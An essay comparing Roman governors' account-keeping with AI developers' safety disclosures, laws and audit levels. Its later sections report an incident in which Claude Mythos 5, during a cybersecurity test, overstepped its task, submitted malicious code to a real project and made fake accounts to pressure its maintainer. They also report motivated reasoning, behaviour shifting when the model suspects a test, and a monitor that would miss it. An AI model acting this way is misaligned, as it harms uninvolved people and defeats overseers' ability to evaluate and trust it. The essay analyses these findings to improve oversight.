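According to Cicero, Verres did not dare to submit his Cilician accounts until the court had convicted Dolabella. He persuaded the Senate to give him more time by saying that his account books had been sealed by Dolabella's accusers, though Cicero says Verres could have copied them. By the time Verres submitted the accounts, Dolabella, the only man who could have spotted an error in them, was in exile.

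Verres had helped to convict Dolabella. The prosecutor, Marcus Scaurus, showed Verres a huge volume about Verres's own crimes, and Verres then gave whatever evidence Scaurus wanted. If Cicero is right, Verres saved himself from prosecution and got rid of the one person who could contradict his account books.

Dolabella's figures outlasted his career because the court had used them to assess the damages he owed, and Cicero could have an extract read aloud years later. But Dolabella was no longer in Rome to explain them. Cicero may also have dismissed a real difficulty as an excuse, since a man whose books are under seal might struggle to copy them. Still, the Senate had accepted the delay, and a second record is much less useful if one of the two authors can choose when to submit his.

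After Sicily, Verres tried again, asking the senators to let him wait for his quaestors and telling them that Dolabella had once received the same permission. Cicero joked that they agreed because they liked the omen, since Dolabella had been convicted.

### Three copies of one account

The Julian law of 59 BC dealt with a different danger, that somebody might change an account after submitting it. A governor had to leave copies in two cities of his province and submit an identical one at the treasury. Cicero left his at Laodicea and Apamea, which he considered the two chief cities. Anyone who altered the version in Rome would have had to alter both copies in Asia Minor to hide the change.

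Cicero's letter to Mescinius Rufus shows that the rule worked, perhaps to Rufus's disadvantage. In one dispute, over 100,000 sesterces, Cicero wrote that the mistake, if it was one, seemed to have come from Rufus's brother and Cicero's own clerk. He said he could not correct it because he had already deposited the accounts and left the province. Rufus also raised an entry of 900,000 sesterces. Cicero answered that he had entered it as Rufus or his brother wished, and that he would have to consider what changes the laws still allowed.

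Rufus evidently felt that Cicero had bypassed him by hurrying to submit the accounts in Rome without waiting for him. Cicero explained that depositing them in the province had amounted to submitting them. The text was fixed by then, so waiting would only have been a courtesy. Under the older custom, the two men would have settled the accounts together near Rome, where the quaestor could still object. The new law made the record harder to tamper with, but it also meant that a quaestor had to object while the governor was still in command.

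Rufus could still put his own version in his own accounts. Cicero told him that he had not been obliged to make one of his entries match Cicero's, though the Latin of the passage is uncertain. Keeping his own record may have been Rufus's most useful protection, because he could do it without Cicero admitting that anything was wrong.

Identical copies can't replace a second record, because a figure that is false in the original will be false in all three places. Verres's three-line account would have been no more informative in Laodicea than in Rome. The copies could have helped if people in the province had read them and noticed, for example, that a governor claimed to have paid for grain they had never sold. Cicero's letter does not mention anyone doing so.

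The older custom also had a weakness, because two men who go through their accounts together can agree on a false figure as well as correct honest mistakes. Dolabella's and Verres's books were revealing partly because the two men had not made them match.

### Cato and Scipio's spending

A quaestor could also take his complaint to Rome in person. Cato the Elder, great-grandfather of the Cato who reformed the treasury, served as quaestor to Scipio Africanus in Sicily in 204 BC, before the invasion of Africa. According to Plutarch's *Life of Cato the Elder*, Cato accused Scipio of spending lavishly on his soldiers and, worse, spoiling their discipline. Scipio replied that he had no use for a stingy quaestor, and that he owed Rome an account of his deeds, not of its money.

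In Plutarch's story, Cato then left Sicily and joined Scipio's rival, Fabius Maximus, in denouncing Scipio before the Senate. The Romans sent tribunes with authority to bring Scipio back if the charges were true. Scipio persuaded them that victory depended on preparation and that his pleasures did not distract him from serious work, then sailed for Africa.

Livy, who wrote about a century before Plutarch, says instead that the inquiry followed complaints from the town of Locri in southern Italy about Pleminius, an officer Scipio had left in charge there. He also says that Cato was still quaestor when the fleet sailed for Africa, and shared command of the warships on its left side. If so, Cato either never deserted his commander or had come back. Plutarch liked stories about character, and he or an earlier writer may have moved the two men's later hostility back to the year they served together.

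If Plutarch is right, Cato could accuse Scipio because he had a powerful senator's support, and he still lost. The tribunes decided that Scipio was fit to fight a war, but they seem not to have addressed Cato's complaint about spending, since Plutarch doesn't mention anyone examining it.

### What AI developers publish

An internal evaluator does not normally submit a separate account. The company combines the work of many people into one document and publishes it under its own name. For a major model, this is usually a system card, which describes the tests the company ran before release and what it concluded from them.

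Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers the models' ability to help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, and their safeguards and behaviour. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different restrictions, and only vetted users can get Mythos. Anthropic says METR's outside tests were consistent with its own assessment on AI research. For most of the other findings, readers have to rely on the company's own account.

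In the card, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, those that do not reliably act as their developers intend, from "very low" to "low", saying that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. An outside body had reported one of those incidents, so this second record probably helped to change Anthropic's own.

Developers also publish longer risk reports, often with parts removed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on what the company redacts and another in which Claude reviews the risk assessment. A model may well catch errors in an argument, but Claude is not an outside reader of a report about itself.

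A company can write a candid system card and still leave outsiders in the position of the treasury clerks, who could check whether Verres's three lines added up but not whether the money had been at Ariminum. Brundage and colleagues point out that public documents rarely contain enough detail for outsiders to tell whether a company softened or withheld a bad result.

### What the laws require

Developers used to decide for themselves what to publish. Three American states and the European Union have now set minimum requirements:

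| Rules | When they apply | What developers must disclose | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | A safety framework, a report on each new model, and critical safety incidents within 15 days | None required, but the largest developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | A safety framework, and critical safety incidents within 72 hours | None required |
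| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Broadly similar to California and New York | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Legal duties behind it began in August 2025 | A safety framework and model reports, sent to the EU's AI Office, and serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Outside evaluators for the riskiest models, with exceptions |

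The state laws place their main duties on the largest developers. New York's applies to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), by the trade publication The Paypers. That fine is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue, so the embarrassment of a public violation may matter more.

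The California and New York laws require a company to submit its own account, which is roughly what Rome required of a governor. A deadline for reporting incidents helps, because a developer can't wait, as Verres did, until the people who might contradict its account have gone. But the developer itself usually discovers the incident, decides whether it is serious enough to report, and describes it.

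Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring someone outside the company to read the record. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers.

Companies choose whether to sign the EU code, but the law behind it binds them either way. A signatory can skip outside evaluation if its model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if it has searched and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception is hard to do without when so few people can do the work, but it gives developers little reason to help train more.

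### How much an auditor can see

An audit can mean anything from a few weeks of testing to years of supervision. To make the difference plain, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | Length | What auditors can see | Feasible when the paper appeared in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safeguards on or off, and a little internal information | Yes |
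| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the system's internals, test logs, records of decisions, and staff from several departments | Soon, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model in full, and any area that worries the auditors | No |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The company's systems, hardware and management, in enough depth to detect deliberate deception | No |

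They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. Even AAL-1 lets an auditor test the model directly, an advantage the treasury clerks lacked.

At AAL-2, auditors would also repeat a sample of the company's own tests. This comes closest to comparing Verres's books with Dolabella's. If an internal evaluator or their manager had softened a result, the auditors' result might not match it. The auditors would also check whether the model they had tested was the one customers were using.

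The first two levels can catch mistakes, but are less likely to catch fraud. A company that wanted to deceive its auditors could hide a dangerous model from them. Brundage and colleagues describe a related problem, "portfolio blindness", in which auditors examine the best-behaved system and miss a riskier one elsewhere in the company. Their audit of the first system may still be accurate. An audit can also go out of date within days if the company relaxes a filter or gives a model a new tool, so Brundage and colleagues want every finding to list its assumptions and to lapse when those no longer hold.

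A narrower standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluator's independence, access to the model and freedom to publish. It was drawn up by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that carry out such evaluations. A standard like this helps readers judge whether the company could influence what the evaluator reported, which an assurance level does not settle by itself because it describes only how thorough the audit was.

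### Two reports on one test

In October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic each published an analysis of the same failed test. In July, while AISI was testing how well models could solve cybersecurity challenges, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task and attacked people who had nothing to do with the test. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

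According to its *Incident Report*, AISI discovered the problem itself on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. It made the incident public a week later.

The basic counts agree where they can be compared. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs with several models and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorised actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. If those 43 were among the 122, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in about 21% of its runs, while the other models together did so in one run out of 79.

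In AISI's full analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether Mythos 5 had honestly mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. They took the model's summary of its work from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was real and uninvolved, and let the model continue from there in a simulation.

With about four pieces of evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. It still attacked in every trial even with 16 pieces of evidence. When the researchers also inserted an instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

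The researchers also listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and found none for thinking the maintainer was real. They suspect that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion would let it finish the task. They acknowledge that they rely heavily on the model's own reasoning and answers, which may not reveal why it acted as it did.

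Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". In its analysis of an earlier incident, it had also found that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards treating targets as simulated. The same analysis disclosed that one of Anthropic's own monitoring systems would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour, which a company that only wanted to protect its reputation could have withheld.

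AISI would have looked better if the fault lay mainly with the model, and Anthropic if it lay mainly with the test. But AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards, and it acknowledged that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic accepted that both security failures and the model's behaviour had contributed. Since each organisation admitted something against its own interest, their agreement about Mythos 5 is more convincing than either report would be alone.

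The two accounts were not fully separate, though. AISI (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis as independent, but Järviniemi and colleagues write that the two groups worked closely and discussed their findings. Both groups also studied the same transcripts. This somewhat resembles the older Roman custom in which governor and quaestor went through the accounts together, and it carries a similar risk that both will agree on a mistake. AISI is therefore also giving METR the transcripts for a separate review.

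They disagreed about why newer Claude models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents two competing explanations, improved training and the models' awareness that they were being tested. In AISI's 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved target in 60% of runs, and Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%. But the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that their behaviour was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 considered in just 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell how much of the improvement is real.

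Mythos 5.1 did worse in Anthropic's own simulations. According to eWeek, it took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for its predecessor. This does not contradict AISI's figure of 0.3%, since the two tests used different scenarios and probably counted different things. But someone who had read only AISI's figure might have thought the problem almost solved, and neither test establishes how the model behaves when it does not suspect it is being tested.

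Outside readers of the next system card, for Mythos 5.2, could not settle the matter either. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, examined that card. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts, the model's internal signs of treating the situation as a test were linked to a choice it made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The card gave little or no indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. An outside reader could see that this measurement was missing, but only Anthropic, or someone with similar access, could supply it.

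### When the company chooses the reader

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) could not test every model before its release. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without sending it to AISI first. The company had never bypassed the institute before, and AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The timing looks bad, a month after AISI embarrassed Anthropic, but there are innocent explanations. Over the summer the US government had restricted exports of the earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic said it was working with the government to give more foreign partners access to the new one. Anthropic had also paused some outside cybersecurity tests after the July incident, which would have been a sensible precaution. AISI had access to Mythos 5.1 by October, when it published its results. Anthropic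 had already released the model by then, so nothing AISI found could have affected the decision to release it.

Anthropic agreed to give METR generous but time-limited access to investigate some other incidents, in which Claude models had reached the real internet because of a configuration error. The agreement gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic employees to share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides consent, so if METR found something troubling in the seventh week, it would need Anthropic's permission to keep looking beyond the eighth.

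The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, supports outside assessments "where appropriate". Unless a law or contract defines when an assessment is appropriate, the developer usually decides. Roman governors had less choice because the urban quaestors read everyone's accounts. Verres, however, delayed their review of his for years.

### Secrecy and cost

Publishing everything would be dangerous. A full report on a model's biological abilities might contain the instructions that its safeguards are meant to block, and published test questions could end up in the training data of the next model, which would then score well by remembering the answers. According to AISI's summary of its partners' work, Canada's AI safety institute recommends "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain their aims and methods but withhold hazardous details. For the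 July test, AISI and Anthropic let a few researchers on each side read the full transcripts and gave a larger group a redacted version.

A simple calculation supports this approach. Suppose each reader of a secret report has a 50% chance of noticing an omission and a 1% chance of leaking the contents, independently of the others. With five readers, there is about a 97% chance that someone notices and a 5% chance of a leak. With a hundred readers, someone is almost certain to notice, but the chance of a leak rises to about 63%. The first few outsiders provide nearly all the benefit, but they have to be real outsiders. Five colleagues who trained together and hope for contracts from the same company may all miss or choose to ignore the same omission.

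Secrecy can also be a convenient excuse, because the facts a company would most like to hide from the public, such as a weakness in its safeguards, are often ones it should not publish. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full audit to boards, executives and sometimes regulators, and a summary to everyone else. SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must describe what they removed, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could then compare the two versions, much as Cicero compared Verres's accounts with Dolabella's.

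Outside audits also take time from people who could be improving the model's safeguards, which would burden a small developer more than a large one. Brundage and colleagues accept that a lighter audit may be enough when a mistake would do little harm. They recommend examining slow-changing matters, such as how the company makes decisions, at regular intervals, and doing quicker checks after a release or serious incident, to help audits keep pace with new models.

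An easier measure would be to let the lead evaluator send a separate report to the auditor, as a quaestor sent his own accounts to the treasury. This would take little extra work, since the evaluator has to write up the results anyway, and it would reveal nothing to the public. The evaluator would not have to accuse anyone or rely on whistleblower laws, because the report would be a routine part of the job. If managers softened a finding in the company's version, the auditor would see the difference.

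Managers could respond by pressing the evaluator to make the two reports match, so the evaluator would have to submit first, before seeing the company's draft. Lawyers might object that two conflicting documents would look terrible in court. The risk is real, and it would give executives a reason to settle the disagreement before the release rather than after.
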